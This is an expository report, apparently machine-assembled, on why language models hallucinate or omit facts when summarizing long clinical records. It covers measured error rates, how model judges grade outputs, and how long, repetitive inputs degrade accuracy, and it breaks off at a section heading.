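# Why a single language model hallucinates over long clinical records, and whether few-shot and chain-of-thought prompting help

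## Clinical records, hallucination and the two prompting methods

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by continuing the text it is given. Hospitals have begun to use these models to read patients' files. A doctor asks a question, software places the patient's notes in the model's input, and the model writes an answer. Some answers contain statements that the notes do not support, which researchers call hallucinations. Two inexpensive remedies change only the model's instructions, not the model itself. Few-shot prompting adds a few solved examples, and chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers.

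Some hospitals already routinely use language models to read long clinical records. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, a Stanford Medicine system that gives a model a patient's whole timeline, often spanning several years. The system had more than 3,400 active users in July 2026, according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* page.

### What a clinical record contains

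A clinical record is one patient's electronic file. Part of it is tables, such as laboratory results and prescriptions, and the rest is free text written by doctors, nurses, therapists and front-desk staff. Each contact with the patient produces a new note, so the text is organized by date and author instead of by medical problem. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, point out that the history of one chronic illness can be spread over hundreds of notes.

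Clinicians write these notes in a hurry, for colleagues. The *MedAlign* paper (Fleming, Lozano and colleagues, 2023), which presents a test set of clinicians' requests about real records, prints a synthetic note about a "55 yo F" with "DM" and "HL", meaning a 55-year-old woman with diabetes mellitus and hyperlipidemia (high blood fats). The note mentions in passing that she took aspirin at home until her doctors switched her to Eliquis, a brand name for the anticoagulant apixaban. Searching the note for "apixaban" finds nothing, and a reader who stops at "aspirin" would wrongly conclude that she still takes it.

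Much of the text in clinical records is copied. Steinkamp's team examined 104 million notes written between 2015 and 2020 in the University of Pennsylvania's health system, and counted a run of ten words as duplicate if it had already appeared in the same patient's file. By this measure, 50.1% of all words were duplicates, and nearly half of the duplicate text came from a different author. The share of duplicate text rose from 33.0% in notes from 2015 to 54.2% in those from 2020. These figures probably understate the repetition because the method misses paraphrase, although shared templates may account for some of the overlap between authors.

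Copied text can introduce errors into a record because a statement that was true when first written may be false a few days later. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, checked the copied passages in 173 intensive-care notes against drug charts, orders and imaging reports. They found at least one error in 86% of the notes. One note contained the phrase "stopping dobutamine", a heart drug, although staff had restarted it since the author first wrote the sentence. About a tenth of the 521 errors were outdated statements like this one, and most of the others were omissions. The notes came from trainee doctors in one unit and had a single reviewer, so the rate may not apply to other wards.

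Medication lists become outdated in the same way. New notes often copy the list from elsewhere in the chart, according to *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings*, and the list may already have been wrong. *Discrepancies in patients' medication lists from pharmacies in Sweden* reports that, of 327 patients interviewed, 39.4% had at least one prescription on their printed pharmacy list that was no longer current, and 32.4% took a prescribed drug that was missing from the list. A review cited in *Implementation of a shared medication list in primary care* found discrepancies in up to 60–67% of the medication histories that hospital staff recorded at admission. A drug's presence on a list is therefore fairly weak evidence that the patient takes it.

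Clinical records vary widely in length. Models count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a model's context window is the most text it can take in at once. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Evidence Localization in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2026) reports an average of about 5,290 tokens per record in the N2C2 collection, which researchers use to test the matching of patients to clinical trials. The Finnish records in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) range from 1,420 to 26,739 tokens. The 276 full records in MedAlign range from 9,390 to 496,148 tokens, and more than 80% of them exceed 32,000, though these counts include tabular data and formatting code as well as notes. ChatEHR accepts up to twenty million tokens and splits a record into chunks when it exceeds the chosen model's context window. Most patients' files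 are much smaller. In the Pennsylvania data, the median was 4,285 words, while a minority of very long files raised the mean to 16,826.

### How a model writes an answer

The model first splits its input into tokens. It then computes P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens before it, where x₁ to xₜ₋₁ are the question, the notes and any of the answer written so far. The software picks one token, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, adjusted during training on a very large body of text. The weights encode a good deal of medical knowledge, along with strong patterns in what clinical documents usually contain.

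Each word of an answer can therefore come from the notes in the input or from patterns in the model's weights, and the finished text doesn't show which. Roustan and Bastardot (2025) stress in *The Clinicians’ Guide to Large Language Models* that factual accuracy is not the goal of next-token prediction. The output is accurate when the likely continuation is also true, as it often is for a typical patient.

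### An invented patient

The running example is an invented patient whose record has sixty notes. A note from 2019 lists metformin, a common drug for type 2 diabetes. A 2023 note from the kidney clinic records that metformin was stopped because the patient's eGFR (estimated glomerular filtration rate, a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood) had fallen to 25. In two later notes, other authors copy the old medication list with metformin still on it. No note mentions penicillin or contains a general statement about drug allergies.

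A doctor might ask whether a patient takes metformin now and whether the patient is allergic to penicillin. Both are ordinary requests. Medical Economics (2025) gave "Does this patient have any allergies?" as an example of what clinicians could ask ChatEHR.

The best answer to the first question is no, because the kidney clinic stopped the drug in 2023 and no later note records a decision to restart it. A careful answer would add that two later lists still include metformin and that someone should check with the patient. To reach this answer, the reader has to distinguish a decision from a copied list. Finding the word "metformin" isn't enough, because it appears in at least four places, and trusting the newest note doesn't work either, because the newest mention is wrong.

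The record contains no answer to the second question, and a good reply states that, such as by saying "No penicillin allergy is documented." Replying "The patient is not allergic to penicillin" would be inaccurate because it turns missing information into a clinical finding, and a prescriber might act on it.

### Hallucination, omission and their rival names

Here, a hallucination is a statement by a model that its source or established knowledge does not support, however plausible it sounds. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) gives the example of a model producing patient history or symptoms that conflict with the original note. Some medical authors prefer "confabulation" because in medicine a hallucination is a sensory experience without a stimulus.

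Hallucinations can be judged against the supplied record or against medical knowledge. A faithfulness error is a statement that contradicts the record or is absent from it. "The patient takes metformin" contradicts the kidney-clinic decision, and "The patient is not allergic to penicillin" has no basis in the sixty notes. A factuality error is a statement that is false according to medical knowledge, or that medical knowledge cannot support. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (Jang, Joshi and Yu, 2026) gives as an example the false claim that metformin is first-line therapy in type 1 diabetes, when it is first-line in type 2.

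Medical accuracy and faithfulness to the record don't always go together. A model may describe metformin correctly and still misreport whether the patient takes it. It may also copy a wrong dose exactly as the doctor typed it, which is faithful to the record but medically wrong.

An omission is a relevant fact in the record that the output leaves out. Stanford University (2026) describes one from a trial of AI-written discharge summaries. The summary correctly noted that a patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment and was taking the oral drugs as a preventive measure for an unrelated condition. One physician thought the omission likely to cause moderate harm, while independent reviewers saw no risk. Omissions need to be counted separately from false statements, because a summary can leave out a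 relevant fact even when every sentence in it is true.

Authors define these terms differently, which affects the rates they report. Shah and colleagues use "hallucination" for statements that cannot be found in the record and "inaccuracy" for statements that contradict it. Jang and colleagues define contextual inconsistency, their main type of faithfulness error, to include both, but the rate they report counts only contradictions. Shah's hallucination rate and Jang's contextual inconsistency rate therefore count entirely different errors. Jang's team also counts logical inconsistency, where an answer contradicts itself, for instance by calling kidney function normal and then adjusting a dose for kidney impairment.

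*Med-HEAL* (Liao, Franco and colleagues, 2026), a collection of model errors on hospital records, lists omission alongside fabrication. It also distinguishes two mistakes that long records make more likely. In context confusion, the model reports a procedure from the first admission when the question was about the second. In temporal error, it puts events in the wrong order, such as saying that antibiotics were started after the culture results when staff had started them two days earlier. Both are faithfulness errors in this report's terms.

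Researchers often measure hallucination by breaking an answer into single-fact claims and checking each against the record or a medical reference. The claim-level hallucination rate is the share of claims that fail. If a model writes that the invented patient has reduced kidney function and takes metformin, one of the two claims fails, and the rate for that answer is 0.5. Because answers contain many claims, a second language model, called a model judge, usually does the checking. The reliability of its grades depends on how well they match human grades on a sample.

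### The same question, prompted three ways

A prompt is the full text that the model receives. A zero-shot prompt contains the instruction and the record but no solved examples. *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (2025) includes a typical one. It contains the patient's notes in date order, a question, and an instruction to "answer the question correctly and shortly". It doesn't explicitly allow the model to say that the notes lack the answer.

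The table shows how a hospital might ask the metformin question using each method. The wording and the two extra patients in the few-shot version are invented.

| Method | What accompanies the sixty notes |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | "Does the patient take metformin now? Answer in one sentence." |
| Few-shot | Two solved cases come first. "Notes list warfarin in 2018. Cardiology stops it in 2020 after a bleed. A 2021 list still includes it. Does the patient take warfarin now? No, cardiology stopped it in 2020 and no later note restarts it." "No note mentions latex. Is the patient allergic to latex? The notes contain no information on this." Then: "Does the patient take metformin now? Answer in one sentence." |
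| Chain of thought | "Does the patient take metformin now? First list every mention of metformin with its date. Then decide which mentions record a decision and which repeat an old list. Then answer." |

Few-shot prompting adds examples to the text the model continues. It does not change the model's weights, so the examples affect only the response to that prompt. They can show a format, a level of detail or, as in the latex case, that "no information" is an acceptable answer, but they cannot add facts about the patient. Designers also have to choose the examples. Liao and colleagues tried several kinds, including correct answers alone and hallucinated answers paired with corrections.

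Chain-of-thought prompting affects the answer through the intermediate steps the model writes first. Once the model has written "2023: kidney clinic stops metformin", it uses that line to predict the rest of its output, so the step can steer the answer whether it is right or wrong. Few-shot and chain-of-thought prompting are easy to combine, since solved examples can include their reasoning. The two methods are harder to compare in a reasoning model, because it is trained to reason at length before answering whether or not the prompt asks for it.

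All three prompts in the table go to a single-agent system, in which one model reads the input and answers alone. A multi-agent system uses several model instances with set roles, which exchange or merge their outputs. Retrieval changes the input. A search step selects passages, such as the four or five notes that mention metformin, and the model receives them in place of the whole record or alongside it.

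### MIMIC and EHRNoteQA

Privacy law keeps most clinical records away from researchers, so a large part of the evidence comes from one hospital. MIMIC-IV is a database of patients who entered the emergency department or an intensive care unit at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2008 and 2019. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes how software replaced names and other identifiers in the notes with three underscores and shifted each patient's dates by a fixed amount to preserve the intervals between events. Anyone who completes a training course and signs a data use agreement can apply for access. The current release covers about 364,627 people and 546,028 hospital stays, according to *M3*, a paper on querying the database in plain language.

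The free text is narrower than those totals suggest. *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) lists only two kinds of note: 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients, and 2.3 million radiology reports. The invented patient's kidney-clinic note would therefore not be in MIMIC-IV. A clinician writes a discharge summary at the end of a hospital stay to cover the whole stay, and so has already done some of the sorting that a model would have to do with a raw record. The curators also removed the social history and discharge instructions from each summary to protect privacy.

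*EHRNoteQA* (Kweon, Kim and colleagues, 2024) is a set of 962 questions on these discharge summaries, each about a different patient, drawing on 1,659 summaries. GPT-4 drafted a question, a correct answer and four wrong options for each of 1,000 patients. Three clinicians then discarded 38 questions, reworded 206, corrected 338 answers and replaced hundreds of wrong options that were too easy to rule out. Some questions require a comparison across admissions, such as how a patient's medication changed between two visits. A model can answer by choosing among the five options or in its own words, and GPT-4 grades the result. On a sample of 270 free-text answers, GPT-4's agreement with three clinicians (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement) ranged from 0.757 to 0.880, compared with 0.808 to 0.903 among the clinicians themselves. GPT-4 was also one of the 27 models tested, so its own score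 could be biased because it drafted the questions and graded the answers.

EHRNoteQA has two limits as a test of long records. Kweon and colleagues capped each patient's summaries at 7,000 tokens to fit the models of the time, and this excluded about 30% of the patients in MIMIC-IV. Every question also comes with a complete answer, so the set can test something close to the metformin question but can do little to test the penicillin one.

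## How often models invent content when they read patient records

Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of such summaries. For *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (2026), Heydari and Alavi searched the literature up to July 2026 and found no agreed definition of "hallucination", which makes rates hard to compare. Only five of the 21 sources they included were empirical.

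### Computing a claim-level rate

Jang and colleagues have a model split each output into single-fact claims, replacing pronouns with the nouns they stand for, keeping negations intact and dropping near-duplicates. A model judge then labels each claim supported by the source, contradicted by it or absent from it, and the researchers average the share of failed claims over all outputs:

rate = (1/N) × Σ (hᵢ / nᵢ)

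Here N is the number of outputs, nᵢ is the number of claims in output i, and hᵢ is the number of those claims that fail.

Suppose a model writes that a patient "has reduced kidney function, takes metformin and has no known drug allergies". The record supports the first claim, contradicts the second and doesn't mention allergies. The hallucination rate for this sentence is 2/3 if claims missing from the record count as failures and 1/3 if only contradictions do. Averaging the rates of separate summaries also gives each claim in a short summary more weight. If one summary has 1 wrong claim in 10 and another has 2 in 40, averaging their rates gives 7.5%, while pooling all 50 claims gives 6%.

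### Three hand-graded studies of GPT-4

Three studies had people with medical training check GPT-4's output line by line, all with short inputs. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) asked models to explain a hospital stay to the patient in plain language. The models read the "brief hospital course", the section of a MIMIC discharge summary that narrates the stay, in texts at most 4,000 characters long. Two sixth-year German medical students independently marked every unsupported or wrong fact, then settled their differences. With a zero-shot prompt, GPT-4 made 9 such errors in 20 summaries, or 0.45 per summary, and left out an average of 0.82 key facts. Llama 2 70B, an open model which the team had fine-tuned on 100 doctor-written summaries, averaged 2.60 errors and 3.77 missing facts.

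In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues gave the June 2023 version of GPT-4 transcripts of 25 mock primary-care consultations, each about 110 sentences long, and had it write the doctor's notes. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows, which produced 450 notes. Two doctors checked each note against its transcript, and a senior clinician resolved their disagreements. Of 12,999 note sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination. Of 49,590 transcript sentences, 1,712 (3.45%) held relevant information that the note left out. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, which had used the baseline prompts in its product.

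*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) tested two models on a sample of 100 emergency visits to the University of California, San Francisco between 2012 and 2023. Each model turned the emergency doctor's note, typically about 800 words long, into a discharge summary, which two emergency-medicine residents reviewed. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 hallucinated in 42% of summaries, omitted something relevant in 47% and contradicted the note in 10%. A third of its summaries had no errors. The older GPT-3.5-turbo hallucinated in 64%, omitted something relevant in 50% and contradicted the note in 36%. Only a tenth of its summaries had no errors.

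GPT-4 produced roughly one unsupported statement for every two documents in all three studies, although the results were reported in different units (0.45 per summary, 1.47% of sentences and 42% of summaries). Asgari's study found 191 hallucinated sentences, or 0.42 per note. Williams's reviewers listed 48 hallucinations in 100 GPT-4 summaries, or 0.48 per summary. The match is partly luck, since the tasks differed and Asgari's team counted contradictions as hallucinations while Williams's team counted them separately.

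### Whole hospital stays and multi-year records

*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), also from UCSF, reports on a harder task. GPT-4 Turbo read all the notes from a hospital stay of three to six days, up to 31,000 tokens, and wrote the narrative part of the discharge summary. Two hospital physicians checked each of 100 narratives without knowing whether a model or a doctor had written it. The model's narratives averaged 0.23 hallucinations, 0.93 inaccuracies and 1.75 omissions.

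Stanford's ChatEHR system provides a more recent measurement on much longer inputs. Shah and colleagues analyzed 719 summaries that clinicians requested between September and December 2025, a period when about 65% of all queries involved at least 120,000 tokens. The summaries averaged 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies each, and half had at most one unsupported claim. A July 2025 pilot gave similar averages of 0.74 and 1.75. ChatEHR chooses a model based on the length of the record, so these rates describe the whole system rather than a single model. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded the summaries.

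| Study | Model | Input | Graders | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hegselmann and colleagues | GPT-4, zero-shot | Hospital-course section, up to 4,000 characters | Two medical students | 0.45 per summary | 0.82 key facts per summary |
| Asgari and colleagues | GPT-4, June 2023 | Mock consultation, about 110 sentences | Two doctors and a senior reviewer | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
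| Williams and colleagues | GPT-4, June 2023 | One emergency note, about 800 words | Two emergency residents | 42% of summaries | 47% of summaries |
| *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* | GPT-4 Turbo | All notes from one stay, up to 31,000 tokens | Two hospital physicians | 0.23 per summary | 1.75 per summary |
| Shah and colleagues | Several, late 2025 | Multi-year records, often over 120,000 tokens | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 per summary | Not counted |

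The mix of errors differs between short and long inputs. On single emergency notes, hallucinations outnumbered inaccuracies by almost five to one. On whole stays and multi-year records, inaccuracies were two to four times as common as hallucinations, possibly because a long record usually contains some version of each fact, such as an old dose or an earlier plan. A model then has more to misreport and fewer gaps to fill. Manual review at Stanford typically found events in the wrong order, confused laboratory values and actions attributed to the wrong person, which fits this explanation. Definitions may also contribute, because the Stanford judge counted overstated certainty as an inaccuracy.

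### Why the rates differ so much

The definition of a hallucination can change the measured rate almost fourfold. In *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), from the clinical-documentation vendor Augnito, a model judge graded 100 AI-written consultation notes under two sets of rules. When it flagged every claim that the transcript did not state explicitly, the mean hallucination rate was 35.2%. The rate fell to 9.1% when the judge used a medical knowledge base and accepted synonyms and any inference that a trained clinician would draw. Human annotators found a rate of 10.4%.

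The lenient rules are reasonable when a patient says "Glucophage" and "metformin" appears in the note, since both names refer to the same drug. They are riskier for the penicillin question, because the second judge accepted standard summary phrases that fit the overall picture, and it could accept "no known drug allergies" on that basis. The close match with the human average is also weaker evidence than it seems, because two graders can reach the same average while flagging different claims.

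Human graders can be strict too. The raters in *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* labeled plausible inferences as hallucinations. In one case, the callers mentioned an altered mental state and a history of cirrhosis, and the model inferred hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver disease. The raters also found clearer mistakes, such as summaries that reported a drug as given when the doctor had only considered it.

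Removing identifying text from records to protect privacy leads models to make errors that they would not make on a hospital's intact records. In the study by Williams and colleagues, 15 of GPT-4's 48 hallucinations filled gaps where software had removed such text. Most of the others added follow-up arrangements or advice on when to return, which often suited the patient but did not appear in the note. When the team excluded these kinds of error, the share of error-free summaries rose from 33% to 47%. MIMIC notes have similar gaps, so studies that use them may overstate how often a model would invent details from an intact record.

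The hallucination rate also depends on the model and the prompt. In *Hallucinations and Key Information Extraction in Medical Texts* (2025), the open model Phi3 produced 150 unsupported and 111 contradicted facts in 100 discharge summaries, while DeepSeekv2 produced 46 and 102, so the gap between them depends mostly on whether unsupported facts count as hallucinations. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, fine-tuned open models hallucinated at rates of 23–25% on reports of stroke-clot removal. Even with the same model and the same 25 transcripts, Asgari and colleagues found 3 hallucinations in one experiment and 54 in another. Their 1.47% rate averages over good and bad prompts, so a hospital using the same model could do much better or worse.

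Hallucination rates can also be low because reviewers did not check closely. In a ten-week Stanford pilot of AI-written hospital-course summaries, treating doctors gave feedback on 100 summaries and reported hallucinations in 2%, inaccuracies in 20% and omissions in 25%, according to TechTarget. These doctors knew the patients, so they would have had little reason to flag a true statement that was missing from the notes. They also gave feedback during ordinary work and probably did not trace every sentence to its source.

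In *CuraView* (2026), a detector flagged 45 of 154 sentences (29%) in discharge summaries that Meditron-7B, a small medical model, wrote for 25 MIMIC patients. The detector was also a language model and no physician checked its flags, so the paper presents the figure as a screening estimate.

### How far to trust a model judge

Researchers use model judges because human grading is slow and people often disagree. Hegselmann and colleagues' annotators needed 12 to 18 minutes per summary, and only 59% of the errors they marked in model-written summaries were found by both annotators. In *CARE* (2026), which presents a method for flagging errors in medical summaries, two clinicians marked 32 and 28 of the same 465 sentences as hallucinated and agreed on 24. In another set of 228 sentences, the clinicians marked 12 and 6 and agreed on only 4. Because people differ this much, the fair test of a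 model judge is whether it agrees with a person as often as two people agree with each other.

Early judges fell well short of that standard. Hegselmann and colleagues asked GPT-4 to find the errors their annotators had marked in model-written summaries. With the best prompt, GPT-4 found about a fifth of them, and only 13% of its flags matched a marked error. Newer models appear to do better, although the task remains hard. On the team's doctor-written summaries, GPT-4 reached an F1 score of 0.20, where 1 means finding every error with no false alarms. Jang and colleagues report 0.415 for GPT-5.4-mini on the same collection, though their scoring method may differ.

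Judging one claim at a time is easier than finding errors in running text. Jang and colleagues used gemma-4-31B-it, an open Google model, as their judge and compared its labels on 350 items with labels from two authors. The judge agreed with the two authors about as well as they agreed with each other. It agreed with them least on logical inconsistency, where it had to decide whether two claims could both be true.

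Even a good judge misses some errors. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports a blind expert review of 100 claims that a judge had accepted. Five were wrong, and all five were near misses, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170. The reviewers had deliberately included extra claims that a second judge disputed. After correcting for this, the paper estimates that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). The error rate was 27.3% among disputed claims and 2.2% among randomly chosen ones, so disagreement between judges can help people choose which claims to check.

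These were answers about guidelines, so a judge may do better or worse on patient records. A miss rate of this size matters most when the measured hallucination rate is low. If a judge flags 2.8% of claims as wrong, all correctly, and 3.2% of the claims it accepts are also wrong, the true rate is about 5.9%, about twice the measured rate.

A judge can also mistake a true statement for a hallucination. The Stanford judge looked for support for each piece of a summary in up to 200 retrieved passages of 500 characters, not in the whole record. If the search missed the right passage, a true statement would look like a hallucination. The judge was also instructed to reject facts that a reader could infer only with outside knowledge, which is close to Augnito's stricter rule.

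### From a claim rate to an error-free document

A low claim-level rate can still leave most documents with an error. If each claim is wrong with probability e, and errors are independent, an output of n claims is entirely correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. Two rates from Jang and colleagues, 0.028 and 0.142, show how quickly this falls. For a summary of 30 claims:

- at e = 0.028, the probability is 0.972³⁰ ≈ 0.43, and the expected number of wrong claims is 0.84;
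- at e = 0.142, the probability is 0.858³⁰ ≈ 0.01, and the expected number is about 4.3.

For 95% of 30-claim summaries to be free of errors, e would have to be about 0.0017, or one wrong claim in almost 600.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one wrong claim does not make the next more likely to be wrong. But errors tend to come in groups, because a model continues from what it has already written. If it wrongly writes that a patient takes metformin, it may add that the drug controls her diabetes and that she should continue it after discharge. Some records are also harder than others. Both effects concentrate errors in fewer documents, so for a given average error rate, more documents are error-free than the formula predicts.

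The ChatEHR figures show this grouping. If unsupported claims occurred independently in summaries of similar length, at the measured average of 2.33 per summary, about 32% of summaries would have none or one. Shah and colleagues found that 50% did. Differences in length probably explain some of the gap, since longer summaries have more room for errors. The total number of errors is the same in both cases, but the summaries with errors tend to contain several.

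### Which errors matter, and where they occur

Asgari and colleagues called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. By this standard, 44% of hallucinations were major, compared with 16.7% of omissions. Omissions were so much more common, however, that they accounted for most of the major errors in these notes (286, compared with 84 hallucinations).

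Hallucinations cluster in the plan, the part of a note that sets out treatment and follow-up. Asgari and colleagues found more major hallucinations there than in any other section, and Williams and colleagues found most of GPT-4's hallucinations either there or under "other" events. Errors in the plan matter because colleagues and patients act on it. They are also likely, because follow-up advice varies little between patients with the same diagnosis and a model can produce a typical version without finding it in the notes. About 30% of the hallucinations in Asgari's study negated something relevant that came up in the consultation. The team considered these the most worrying, because a later reader who sees two conflicting statements may be unable to tell which is true.

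Omissions in the emergency summaries occurred elsewhere, most often in the physical examination, where 20% of GPT-4's summaries left something out, followed by the history of the current complaint, at 10%. Where errors occur also depends on the type of document. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* reports that 9 of 19 hallucinations in a Japanese hospital's rehabilitation summaries concerned physical function. Five of the six outright fabrications in those summaries were major.

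Most individual errors seem unlikely to hurt anyone. In Williams and colleagues' study, an emergency physician scored every GPT-4 error for potential harm from 0 to 7, where 7 is potential for death, and the mean was 0.57. Only three errors scored 4 or more. In the worst, which scored 6, GPT-4 filled in a redacted passage and attributed a patient's vertigo to a likely stroke when the diagnosis was migraine. Of the other two summaries, one left out that staff had activated the emergency stroke protocol, and the other left out an eye pressure measurement. These scores are a rough guide because only one physician assigned them, after the main analysis.

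### Doctors' own error rates

Doctors' summaries contain errors too. In the blinded comparison at UCSF, physicians averaged 1.82 errors per discharge narrative and GPT-4 Turbo averaged 2.91. Most of the difference came from omissions, which averaged 0.86 for physicians and 1.75 for the model. Physicians also had fewer inaccuracies, 0.65 against 0.93. Hallucinations averaged 0.31 for physicians and 0.23 for the model, a difference that was not statistically significant. Reviewers rated a whole narrative's potential for harm at 0.36 out of 7 for physicians and 0.84 for the model.

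Asgari and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had clinicians write notes from the mock consultations. The clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's and fewer omissions. An earlier study they cite found that human-written notes averaged one error and four omissions each.

Hegselmann and colleagues' annotators found 286 unsupported facts in 100 doctor-written summaries, more than six times GPT-4's rate per summary. Many of those facts were probably true, because the annotators checked each summary only against the hospital-course section, while the doctors had also seen the rest of the chart and the patient. GPT-4 had only that section, so any detail it added about a patient was a guess, even if it happened to be right.

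## What a long and repetitive input does to a model

When models read whole hospital stays or multi-year records, they misreport facts more often than they invent them. As the input grows, a model may miss the passage that holds the answer, make less use of it because of its position, take the answer from similar text elsewhere, or reason less well because of the length itself. A better search tool would help a model that misses the passage, but not one that has the right passage and still answers wrongly.

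### How attention spreads over the input

Almost all current language models are transformers, a design in which each token draws information from the tokens before it through a calculation called attention. For each earlier token, the model computes a score for its relevance to the current one. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token i = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the score of token i. The current token receives an average of the earlier tokens' contents, calculated with these weights. The model repeats this calculation many times in parallel and in many successive layers, so one part can link a drug to its dose while another links a note to its date.

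Because attention weights add up to 1, every extra token reduces the share left for the others. If one relevant token scores 5 and every irrelevant token scores 0, the relevant token gets 13% of the weight among 1,000 irrelevant tokens, 1.5% among 10,000 and 0.15% among 100,000. A trained model can compensate by giving relevant tokens higher scores, and an increase of about 2.3 offsets a tenfold increase in length.

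Near-identical passages are harder to handle, because text that resembles the answer gets a score close to the answer's. *Learning to Forget* (2026), a paper on outdated information in a model's input, points out that standard attention includes every stored token in every calculation and has no way to suppress selected tokens, such as those a later passage has replaced.

### Finding a passage, and the effect of its position

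The simplest test of how a model handles a long input is to hide one sentence in unrelated text and ask the model to find it. *TimeStampEval* (2025) summarizes results from such tests. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 found only 27% of the hidden sentences, and GPT-4's recall declined once the input exceeded roughly 64,000 tokens. The later GPT-4.1 reportedly found every sentence anywhere in a million tokens. Finding a sentence that stands out is therefore largely a solved problem. But the sentence that answers a clinical question often doesn't stand out, as with the one note in which the invented patient's metformin is stopped.

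In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models answered best when the relevant document was at the beginning or end of the input. They called the dip in between "lost in the middle". *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that this dip could exceed 20 percentage points for GPT-3.5. Li, Li and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models. They gave each model 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that document between five positions.

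The dip has become much smaller. In English, accuracy varied between the best and worst positions by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and by 6.8 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. Some large models varied more in other languages, such as DeepSeek-V4, which varied by 6.2 points in Arabic. Variation also fell when models reasoned at length before answering. But the other 19 documents were picked at random from the same collection, so they were seldom easy to confuse with the right one. The notes in one patient's record have far more in common.

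Researchers disagree about what causes the dip. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives it mathematically from the transformer's structure and finds it before training. *Lost in the Middle* (Salvatore, Wang and Zhang, 2025) attributes it to training. It argues that tasks requiring distant information lead the model to favor the start of the input, tasks requiring recent information lead it to favor the end, and a mixture of the two produces the dip. The results for GPT-5.2 suggest that training can remove most of the effect even if the structure creates it. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) notes that the dip's shape and severity depend on the model, the length of the input and the task, so a figure from one test is a poor guide to the result of another.

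### Competition from similar text

A question's position in a long input matters much more when the surrounding text resembles the question. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school math problem in the middle or at the end of up to 64,000 tokens of other text. They tested nine models on 50 problems per condition. When the other text was 64,000 tokens of news and encyclopedia prose, three of the five older models did about equally well in both positions. When it was other math problems with worked solutions, one of those three, MiMo-v2-Flash, solved 96% of the problems at the end and 8% in the middle. Across the five older models, 76% of wrong answers in the middle matched a neighboring problem's answer, compared with 22% at the end.

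Newer models lost less accuracy when the surrounding text consisted of worked solutions. At 64,000 tokens, three of the four that Zhang's team tested scored within 6 points of their accuracy with the question at the end of the input. But all four lost between 16 and 56 points when the surrounding text consisted of unanswered problems. Some of this loss may have occurred because the models confused which problem to solve, since the question moved to the middle along with its evidence. A doctor's question usually comes after the record, so the loss is probably smaller in clinical use.

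Similar passages in a clinical record often give different values for the same thing. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, give the example of a patient whose blood pressure is 120 at triage, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge. To report the latest reading, a model must disregard the first two. Their test listed changing values for 46 categories, such as "tools" and "landform", and asked models for the last value in each. As the number of values per category rose from 3 to 400, accuracy fell steadily, roughly in line with the logarithm of that number. It fell even when they kept the total length constant, so the competing values lowered accuracy apart from any effect of length. Telling the models to ignore earlier values helped only slightly.

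Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, ran a similar test on 39 models and asked for either the first or the latest value. Average accuracy on the latest value fell from 94% with three values per category to 3% with 300. At 300 values, accuracy on the first value was still 25%. They also classified 9,753 wrong answers about the latest value, including some from 15 further models. Of those answers, 56% were older values from the same category, and most of the rest gave no value. Only 0.2% were values that appeared nowhere in the input.

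An error of this kind in a clinical answer would be a faithfulness error, even though all the text in it came from the record. It would be hard to catch, because a doctor who searched the record for the reported drug or dose would find it. The weakness affects some models more than others. Claude 4.5 Opus did nearly as well on the latest value as on the first, whereas o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, ranked 1st of the 39 models on the first value and 35th on the latest.

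### Length without distraction

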